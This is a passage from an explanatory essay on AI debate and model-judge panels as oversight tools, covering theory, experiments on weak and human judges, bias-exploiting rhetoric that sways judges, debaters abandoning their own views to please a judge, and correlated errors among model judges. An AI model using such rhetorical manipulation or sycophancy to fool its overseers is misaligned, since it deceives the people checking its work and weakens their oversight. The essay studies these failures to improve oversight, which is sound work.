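This is encouraging when human time is scarce, but reading 20 bits is much easier than deciding whether 20 studies have serious flaws. The result also assumes, again, that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The researchers leave open how many reads a debate needs when the debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is a language model whose workings they can't inspect, or when the judge has to consult people about their values.

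Sometimes a funder may not need a second debater. Chen and colleagues show that a judge can verify one model's work by spot-checking it, provided the conclusion would hold despite errors in a small share of the human judgements. If the conclusion depends on every judgement being correct, spot checks can miss a single error that would change it. No method with a single model works for every such problem, so the theory uses a second model to point to the error.

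### Choosing the rules

In the original game, the models choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In their experiments, however, Irving and colleagues made one side lie, because honesty is the best strategy if the honest side beats any liar, and because human debaters left to choose might both tell the truth out of habit. A funder has another reason to assign sides, since the judge hears no case against the flagging proposal if both models approve of it. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise having one model propose and defend a solution while the other looks for flaws. This arrangement also suits work with many possible answers.

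Debaters should commit to their answers before they start. In the 2018 experiment, an honest program and a lying one saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the programs took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if it didn't. For the flagging proposal, this suggests settling the definition of dishonesty before the debate, so that neither side can change it to escape an objection.

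Speaking order also matters. When the liar did not have to commit, the honest side won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Simultaneous statements would remove this advantage, but the game might be harder for the models to learn, and neither side could answer the other's latest point until the next round. Running the debate twice with the order swapped also removes it, but the judge has to read twice as much, which seems worthwhile for a single funding decision.

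The debate should include enough rebuttals for the judge's opinion to settle. The funder can ask the judge for a provisional verdict after each statement, and if the verdict is still changing at the end, it probably depends on who happened to speak last. The judge should also rule against a debater for one important false claim, even if the debater's other points were good. Competitive debaters usually have to answer every point, but a model that had to do that couldn't narrow the dispute to one line. Deciding a debate on one false claim is harsh on arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence, so Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent can then attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence.

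Length limits keep the exchange readable and leave less room for manipulation. Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to persuade a judge to do something dangerous, and the opponent can expose the attempt in the next turn. That is a guess about people and future models. But too tight a limit would cut off explanations the judge needs.

Quotations let the judge rule on material that is too long to read, provided the debaters can't fake them. Debate isn't useful when the judge can't check any of the evidence, as when two models argue over a coin toss the judge can't see. A program should therefore check every quotation, and the opponent should be able to show the judge the surrounding text. The threat of a check can be enough to deter false claims. In another game from the 2018 paper, the debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each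 may reveal one pixel. If Alice describes a pixel and Bob doesn't reveal it to prove her wrong, he has in effect conceded the point.

### When the last step is a matter of judgement

The theory behind the three newer protocols defines human judgement on the final steps as correct. At best, the guarantees mean that a debate leads to the conclusion people would reach if they could check the whole argument, and that conclusion may be wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces random errors but not widely shared ones, such as belief in the luminiferous aether. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed judges who are wrong about some of the questions as an open problem.

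Conceptual questions are harder still, because people may have no settled judgement for the debate to reach. Suppose Alice defends the flagging team's definition, under which a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training isn't dishonest. Bob describes a developer who deliberately trains a model to believe that an unsafe product is safe, so that the model tells customers the product is safe. Alice replies that the developer is dishonest and the model is only mistaken. The debate has usefully narrowed a dispute about a definition to a dispute about one case, but the judge can't look up the answer to that case, however much further the debaters split the question.

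One response is to treat the verdict as defeasible, meaning that a claim stands as long as it survives challenge. The judge accepts the team's definition of dishonesty if Alice has answered every serious objection so far, and drops it if someone later finds one that nobody can answer. The debate then gives the judge a reason to rely on the definition for now, without having to claim that it is the true meaning of dishonesty.

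As with a red-team pass, how well a win for Alice supports her position depends on the strength of Bob's attack, so the funder should record the objections, the replies and the effort spent looking for a flaw. It also helps to attack from different directions, such as odd cases, the ordinary use of the word and the purpose of the project. If Bob's objections get stronger whenever he has more time, the funder should be wary even if Alice has won every debate so far.

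A bad definition can survive criticism indefinitely if every critic and judge shares the same blind spot. Two incompatible definitions can also both survive, in which case the funder can ask which one serves the project better. The team's definition is reasonable for a tool meant to catch models that state what they don't believe. A funder who wants to protect customers from false safety claims would need a broader one, and Bob's case is a good reason to settle on a definition before paying for four months of work.

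## Whether debate helps judges: the experiments

The theory of debate assumes near-perfect debaters, but experiments have to use existing models and judges. The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions about long texts that they had no time to read, and found that one- or two-round debates over the competing answers did not make them more accurate. Results improved when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In that setting, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can quote what a consultant leaves out. Khan and colleagues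 reported similar gains in 2024 with model debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training the debaters to win made judges more accurate still, while training consultants to persuade did not.

A funder, by contrast, can read the whole flagging proposal. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on several kinds of task, including mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On those problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Elasky and colleagues point out that even on the reading task, debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage. So some of debate's early success probably came from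 giving the judge evidence, not from helping the judge reason.

### A critic that is free to agree

Debate looks better when the consultancy it is compared with is weaker. Most earlier studies made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. If the consultant instead defends its own answer and is right 74% of the time, the same judge would score 74%. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with this tougher alternative, known as open consultancy.

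They also let the critic choose its side. The generator writes a solution, and the critic agrees or disagrees with it. After two rounds of speeches, the judge rules the solution correct or incorrect. In both debate and consultancy, the judge sees the whole problem and solution. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

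In each of the five pairings, one model was both generator and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked something out for itself. For the programming problems, this share comes from a sample of transcripts.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in judge's macro-F1 with debate | Judge did its own check (consultancy, debate) |
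|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

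The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. The gain for the first pairing was only 7.3 points under a simpler judge prompt, which improved the judge's score in consultancy and left its score in debate about the same. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the judge's F1 score rose by 21 to 25 points for incorrect solutions and by only 4 to 7 for correct ones. Judges rejected correct solutions at roughly the same rate as before, so they had not simply become stricter.

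Two things distinguished the pairings that debate helped from those it didn't. One was whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than a judge who saw only the solution. The debating models in all five pairings were better at checking than at solving, which is the advantage that Leike's argument for AI-assisted evaluation relies on. Debate still failed in two pairings, where the judge was already about as good at checking as the critic and so had nothing to gain from the critic's arguments.

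The other was whether the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. The gpt-oss judge usually did some checking of its own in consultancy, but once a critic was added, it mostly summarised what the two sides had written. Adding a critic can therefore make a judge less careful, which is a risk to consider when the judge will be a tired human.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so the critic's verdict alone is about as good. The usual reason for having a judge anyway is that the critic might be untrustworthy. But these critics could take whichever side they thought was right, and nothing rewarded them for misleading the judge. They also erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, whereas CriticGPT often invented flaws. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can make use of an honest critic, but it did not test whether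 the judge can resist a dishonest one.

### One critique gives most of the benefit

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94–99% of the time. On code, consultancy still did worse than debate even with a second consultant, which suggests debate's benefit came from an independent check and not just extra computation.

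The cheap version, with one answer, one critique and one verdict, is adversarial review without an auditor, and a funder could reasonably start there. However, I expect rebuttals to matter more for a research proposal than for code. A judge can often confirm a counterexample to a program directly, but how serious an objection to a proposal is may depend on a reply that only the team can give. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether rebuttals are useful when debate is used as a training reward.

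Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, so they call their two conditions a hypothesis that their results support. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more, or whether both just reflect how capable the models are.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, recommends an audit on each new kind of work before relying on debate. The audit checks whether the critic classifies better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

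For the flagging proposal, the funder could collect 60 claims from finished lie-detection projects, 30 that held up and 30 that didn't, and hide the results. The judge and the critic each sort the claims alone. If the judge gets a macro-F1 of 0.60 and the critic gets 0.75, the judge has something to gain from the critic, although with 60 claims a much smaller gap could easily be luck. Next, the funder gives the judge the critic's objections and reads a sample of the verdicts. If the judge recalculated a figure or looked up a passage, debate may well help. If it only wrote that the critic had raised serious concerns, the funder should change the judge or its instructions before paying for longer debates.

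### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges of contested questions often start with an opinion, unlike judges of a grid puzzle. Michael and colleagues had not tested whether debate works on judges who already hold one.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Experts had already labelled each claim true or false by checking it against journal articles. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds.

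| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Each protocol had 448 sessions. Debate helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was large only for the mainstream group, and for sceptics it could have been due to chance.

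The consultancy results show that one persuasive model can easily mislead judges. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% ended with the right answer. When they started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, 75% switched to the right answer. Judges moved towards the consultant's answer in both cases, so the overall effect depended on whether the consultant was right.

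Debate also made people's confidence more accurate than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than people scored after consultancy.

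In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and the history of supersonic aircraft. For each debate they wrote one true and one false statement. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five conditions.

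Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy it changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only modestly above it, so some of the 16-point rise may just be a return from an unlucky start.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. Some participants read a debate about American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s, then said whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. 58.4% of their answers were right, close to the figure for people questioned on the debated statement itself. But this was not significantly better than chance, so the evidence that debate corrects a wider belief is weak.

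Judges were more often correct when they were confident. Across the people who judged debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of verdicts given with at least 75% confidence. A funder could act on the confident verdicts and examine the rest more closely, though only about a quarter of verdicts met a threshold of 85% confidence.

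### Model judges

Debate helped the model judges much less. Most already had the relevant subject knowledge, so their accuracy started high and had little room to improve. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may have been chance, and did no better under consultancy. Three other large models barely changed or improved slightly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, about the accuracy of guessing.

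Carro and colleagues then used instructions to give the judges true or false general beliefs, to imitate people with prior opinions. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief, 13% picked the true statement before the debate and 8% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. The instructions asked each model to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its view may have been following the instruction to answer from it, so this is a poor imitation of a stubborn person.

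Rahman and colleagues had a more encouraging result, with debate beating consultancy for every kind of judge they tested. GPT-4o judges given personas based on the human participants' demographic details and COVID-19 views reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew those details. Without personas, GPT-4o judges reached 69.8%, about the same as people.

### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. Carro and colleagues compared voting with discussion among their human judges. They got the voting results by regrouping participants from the other conditions rather than running a separate experiment.

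| How people reached a verdict | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among two to four people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between one person and two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the two voting gains were statistically significant. Weighting votes by confidence gave the best result, which fits the finding that confident judges were more often right. Discussion after the debate produced no measurable gain, so a funder with three human judges should probably collect their verdicts before they confer.

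Experiments with panels of models showed why discussion can do harm. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, while judges in the majority did so 8% of the time. When the panel had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time. Judges who alone held the right answer gave it up more often than judges who alone held a wrong answer corrected it, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. Forcing agreement cut the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%, and most of the loss occurred in panels that had started with a correct majority.

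Seven-judge panels with different models and personas improved from 58% to 64% through discussion. It isn't clear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas caused the improvement. Going from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain in any version, so seven copies of one model are probably not worth the money.

### Why the results differ

Debate helped most reliably when it gave the judge useful information the judge lacked. In the reading experiments, this was a quotation from the hidden text. Rahman and colleagues' debaters could cite sources, and Carro and colleagues' participants were reading about unfamiliar technology. The successful judges in Elasky and colleagues' study could see everything, but the critic had done work they hadn't, such as finding an input that broke the program. Carro and colleagues' model judges mostly had the facts already, and any false beliefs came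 from their instructions, so new information could do little to help them.

The gap in ability between judge and debater also matters, though the studies disagree about how. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their results. They tentatively suggest that Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater in ability to learn from it. This explanation does not fit well with their human judges, who presumably had the largest gap and still benefited from debate.

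Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the ability of judges and debaters more systematically. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while debaters' success stayed flat as they became more capable, roughly as one would expect if equal improvements in the two debaters cancel out. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate gave the overseer the best odds of the study's four oversight games at a given gap in ability. The odds fell in every game as the gap widened in the overseen model's favour. The debate result assumes that the two debaters actually oppose each other.

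People and models may also judge differently for reasons unrelated to ability. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models trained to answer questions directly have had little practice at judging debates. If so, training the judge better could change these results, even if the rules of debate stayed the same.

In all of these experiments, the debaters argued in ordinary prose. None used the stricter protocols from the theory, in which one model has to split a claim into parts, so the results neither confirm nor refute the guarantees for those protocols. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of the ordinary-prose format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

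### Questions with no answer to score

Every accuracy figure so far comes from questions with known answers, including the COVID-19 claims, which were controversial but had expert labels. These studies bear on the factual parts of the flagging proposal, such as whether the test topics overlap with the training topics, but they are only indirect evidence about what should count as dishonesty. Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on political and ethical questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, who tested debate as a training reward in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), express the same reservation about value judgements.

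Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on questions with no ground truth. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models answered several wordings of each question, several times over, and the researchers kept the 145 questions on which every model's view was stable. The same models then debated these questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. The judge's verdicts couldn't be marked right or wrong, so the researchers examined what made a debater win.

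The second debater won far more than half the debates in all but one of the pairings when it could read the first debater's argument before replying. Moving second helped the honest side in the 2018 digit experiment, but on a moral dilemma the advantage only biases the result.

The debaters also often gave up their own view to defend the judge's presumed one. Before each debate with alternating turns, one model read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it, then chose which side to defend. For instance, a model that put duty ahead of retribution would read that the judge was vindictive. Without a description, the models rarely abandoned their own view. A funder who tells the debaters what the judge believes may therefore never hear the best case against that belief.

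In the debates, Haiku had instructions to be objective and no assigned personality. It still chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models argued or which side each took. It seems that either Haiku's initial view mattered more than the arguments, or one side of each question was easier to defend. Without an answer key, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

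Models won more often when they defended their own view, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. I find this only weakly persuasive, because models from different developers may share many moral opinions, and a debater defending its own view may often have been defending the view of the judge, Haiku, as well. A second model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the writer's view. It rated the insincere ones clearer and more relevant, even though debaters had won less often with Haiku when they argued against their own view.

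*Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) describes an experiment that used real research. Havranek and Irsova asked researchers to rank three AI reports on their own economics meta-analyses, 44 in all, by how much each report would help improve the paper. One report came from a single pass by a leading model. The other two came from tools they had built, and expected to win, in which several models debated. They conclude that debate probably doesn't improve the feedback, at least for papers of this kind. This experiment is closer to the funder's situation than a grid puzzle is, although the models wrote each debate report together, with no judge choosing between two sides, and researchers may undervalue criticism they dislike.

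The funder therefore has little evidence that a debate would improve the judge's verdict in the dispute over the definition of dishonesty. A debate can still bring out cases the judge had not considered, such as the developer who trains a model to believe that an unsafe product is safe. The funder can have the judge write down a view before the debate, keep it from the debaters, and run the debate again with the two models' sides swapped. If the verdict matches the judge's first opinion every time and the reasons don't mention anything from the debate, the judge is probably just repeating that opinion.

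## Reaching a verdict: judges, panels and shared errors

After a review, a red-team pass or a debate, the judge has a list of objections and replies and has to turn it into a decision. Counting the objections would be a mistake, because a critic can nearly always add minor ones. Instead, the judge should check each objection, estimate how much of the work depends on the point under attack, and record which objections decided the verdict. For the flagging proposal, the record might look like this:

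| Objection | Result of the check | Centrality | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule about hedging would pass the planned test | True | High | Write new test answers |
| Four test topics could easily miss a failure on one topic in five | True | High | Add topics or narrow the claim |
| The test topics appear in the training data | False | High | None needed |
| The definition of dishonesty leaves out learned falsehoods | Unresolved | Medium | The funder has to choose |
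| The timetable is vague | True | Low | Add dates |

The judge sends the proposal back for revision. To find out which objections decided this, the judge should ask whether each would have been enough by itself, as well as whether removing it would change the verdict. Either of the first two would have been enough, but the vague timetable wouldn't. Removing one objection at a time wouldn't show this, because with either of the first two gone, the other is still enough to send the proposal back. If the team later finds a bug in the program that tested the hedging rule, the funder can see from the record that the verdict still stands.

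A judge's written explanation is weaker evidence of what decided its verdict than rerunning the judge without the argument it cites. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) used language models as jurors, who read debates about which of two answers was better. Of 500 explanations they wrote, 94% referred explicitly to the debate. These references make the verdicts easier to audit, but a juror can cite an argument that had no effect on its vote.

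### How rhetoric moves human judges

Even a judge who reads everything may respond to how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, only one of them guilty, and participants earned a bonus for picking the culprit. In most of the debates, one debater used a technique meant to exploit a known bias. That debater accused the culprit in some of these debates and the innocent suspect in the others, so the researchers could separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right.

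Overall, the techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of the time if it used one.

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift in verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an extra reason | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | Returned to early information to reinforce first impressions | 9.2 points |
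| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added nothing | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |

None of the four results is statistically significant alone, so the study can't show which technique works, or whether one works better than another.

The researchers had also selected the manipulations for effect. Six models judged each manipulated debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and they rewrote the others until they passed. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from manipulations that had already worked on a model, and ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. This selection is realistic for training, though, because a debater rewarded for winning will also keep whatever works. Manipulations chosen with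 model judges then worked on people, which is worrying because a developer or a model could easily search for them the same way.

On the other hand, the design removed debate's main protection. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could answer the original argument but couldn't point out the new fallacy or explain that the jargon was empty. A real opponent could do both, and might use the same techniques itself.

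It isn't clear how much pointing out a technique would help. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used one. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Participants who explained their verdicts in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though they may have been more careful readers anyway. The gap still fits the suggestion by Liu and colleagues that judges should assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote. Research that the paper cites found that similar checklists made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent, but nobody in this study used one. The record for the flagging proposal would serve as a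 checklist if the judge filled it in before choosing a verdict.

### Order, length and familiar style

People in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap suggests a large advantage for the first speaker, but it may partly reflect which suspects looked guilty, because there were only four stories and each kept the same speaking order throughout. In Carro and colleagues' earlier debates on moral questions, a model judge usually favoured the second speaker. A funder can't assume that the same speaking position always has the advantage, so correcting for it by a fixed amount would be risky.

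The safer remedy is to judge twice, swapping the order the second time. In experiments by Harrasse and colleagues, a single GPT-4-Turbo juror picked the same answer in both orders 81.7% of the time, though newer models may be more consistent. If the two verdicts differ, the judge should treat the case as undecided and look again at the objections. If they agree, the funder has ruled out order as a source of error, but no others.

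Length is harder to correct for. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) measured the correlation between an answer's length and the score a model judge gave it. It ranged from −0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to give long answers lower scores, to 0.23 for SmolLM2, a very small model that gave them higher ones. Averaging the scores of four judges brought the correlation to 0.01, because their preferences happened to offset each other. But a correlation of zero isn't necessarily right, since a longer answer may be better. A word limit for each side of a debate avoids some of the problem.

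Models may also favour writing from their own family. *CoEval* tested this on a small scale, with GPT-4o mini as both judge and candidate in three subjects. Relative to the other judges, it scored itself 0.04 higher in clinical reasoning and 0.04 lower in law and in drug interactions, on a scale from 0 to 1. These differences are small and inconsistent, but the paper cites other research in which leading models did favour their own families. Using a judge from another developer is an easy precaution.

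Changing the judge can change the verdicts, because some models are much stricter than others. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 science solutions for shortcuts that reach the right answer without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Gemini flagged 26.4% of the solutions, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. A funder who switched from Gemini or Claude to GPT-5.2 could reject far more proposals even if their quality hadn't changed. The funder should therefore first test the new judge on some work that people have already judged.

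### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

A panel can reduce the errors that its members make independently. Suppose five reviewers each catch half the flaws in a proposal. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a particular flaw is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now suppose that one flaw in five is invisible to all of them, perhaps because they accept the same mistaken assumption, and that each catches the remaining flaws 62.5% of the time. Each reviewer still catches half the flaws overall, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Together, though, they miss

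0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁵ ≈ 0.206

or about 21%. Measuring each reviewer's recall separately would not reveal the problem, since every reviewer scores 50% in both cases.

Doubling the panel to ten similar reviewers would only reduce the share of missed flaws to 20%. Replacing one of the original five with a reviewer who also catches half the flaws, but doesn't share the blind spot, would reduce it to about 11%. Replacing one reviewer with a different kind therefore helps more than adding five similar ones, even if the new reviewer is no better overall.

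These figures count a flaw as caught if any reviewer reports it. That rule also lets false objections accumulate, so the panel needs an auditor. A majority vote filters out many false objections, but it can also overrule the only judge who noticed a real flaw. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), panels of three models assessed factual claims for which the evidence conflicted, and in 27 cases a panel wrongly gave a definite verdict. In 13 of those cases, one judge had noticed the conflict but was outvoted. In the other 14, all three judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

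Some panels accept work only if every judge approves it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) recommends this for database code, using a small panel of strong models, because it rejected more of the bad code than a single judge did without rejecting too much good code. Panels of the same size still performed very differently depending on which models were in them. For a research proposal, it would make sense for the auditor to check any serious objection, even if only one judge raised it, and for the judges to vote only on objections that nobody can settle by checking.

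When judges do vote, the benefit depends on how strongly their errors correlate. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the panel's average error. With K judges, each wrong with probability ε, and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, it is

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If five judges' errors are uncorrelated, their average score has one fifth of the variance of a single judge's score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has three fifths of that variance, about the same as averaging 1.7 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be no better than two independent ones.

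The same study took the five models that best judged whether answers were correct and tested all ten possible three-judge panels. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. No debate among the judges beat its strongest member.

### Model judges repeat each other's mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a judge built differently from a language model would make different mistakes. They compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The judges scored essays, conversations and other texts that people had already rated.

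The researchers took the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of texts, and compared them with the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 50.3%. The researchers estimated this from how often each model gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human rating, so a general tendency to mark harshly can't explain most of the gap.

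Perplexity's Decider, a second system of the same type, gave a similar result. Its confident errors were repeated in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%. Jev's figure stayed between 94% and 98% with more expensive language models or requests for more reasoning. The most confident errors are an extreme sample, but across all of Jev's errors, the language models still repeated the wrong answer 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six of the seven sets.

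Some of these errors may not be errors. Several people had rated the texts behind 72 of Jev's 84 confident mistakes, and they had disagreed with each other about 62 of them. On those texts, the models may share a reasonable reading that the average human rating hides. Even so, if models from three companies all reject a proposal, a funder has less evidence than three independent opinions would give.

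Difficulty can also cause shared errors. The judges in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* tended to miss shortcuts in problems that were too hard for them. A panel of models with similar ability may therefore unanimously approve a subtly flawed argument because none of them can follow it. Adding judges of the same ability would make the approval look stronger without making it more reliable.

Judges also make random errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran the OpenAI judge twice on 82 items, it gave the same verdict on 71. Repeated votes can average out this inconsistency, but the juries in their study never did significantly better than the most accurate single judge, which suggests that shared errors were the larger problem.

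### Choosing the members of a panel

The comparison with the best single judge is slightly unfair to panels, because the researchers needed human ratings to know which judge was best. In one of *CoEval*'s experiments, the correlation between four judges' scores and an automatic measure of quality ranged from −0.04 to 0.31. The panel's average scored 0.24. A funder without an answer key could easily pick the worst judge, so a panel is useful as insurance even if it doesn't beat the best one. (The automatic measure mostly compares an answer with a reference text, which is a poor test of quality when many answers could be good.)

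Apartsin and Aperstein argue that a panel's composition matters more than its size. Two judges who agreed well had a reliability score of 0.70, but adding a third and then a fourth, who agreed less with the others, lowered it to 0.45 and then 0.40. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) likewise found that weak judges with strong biases made a simple average worse. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels that checked models' reasoning did about as well with three members as with more, but performance dropped most sharply at two.

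The reliability score in *CoEval* measures agreement, not accuracy, so five judges with the same blind spot would score well. The paper also recommends weighting each judge by its agreement with the rest of the panel, which reduces the influence of judges whose errors are unrelated. When the researchers added six judges that gave random scores, the weighted panel ignored them. But when five judges with the same error joined four good ones, the five looked like the consensus, received all the weight and reversed the ranking.

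Apartsin and Aperstein expect judges from different developers to protect against this, since they are unlikely to share an error. The results from Rao and Callison-Burch make that doubtful. *CoEval* doesn't isolate the effect of using different developers, because the judges with different length preferences also differed greatly in ability. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 573 answers to science questions, they agreed on every one. They were usually right, but any one of them would have given the same verdicts for less money.

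Giving jurors different instructions seems to help in some cases. In *D3*, expanding a jury from one juror to five raised its agreement with human preferences from 72.5% to 81.3%, although every juror was the same GPT-4-Turbo model. Giving the five jurors personas, such as a retired ethics professor and a technology entrepreneur, raised that agreement to 85.1% and agreement between verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped to 94.8%. A persona can direct attention to a neglected consideration, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. The personas added 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and ethics, but only 0.5 on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

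Three judges from different developers would be a reasonable start for the flagging proposal, but giving the judges different tasks would probably help more. One could run programs on the pilot answers, another could read the cited papers, and a human specialist could assess the definition of dishonesty.

### Whether juries prevent judge hacking

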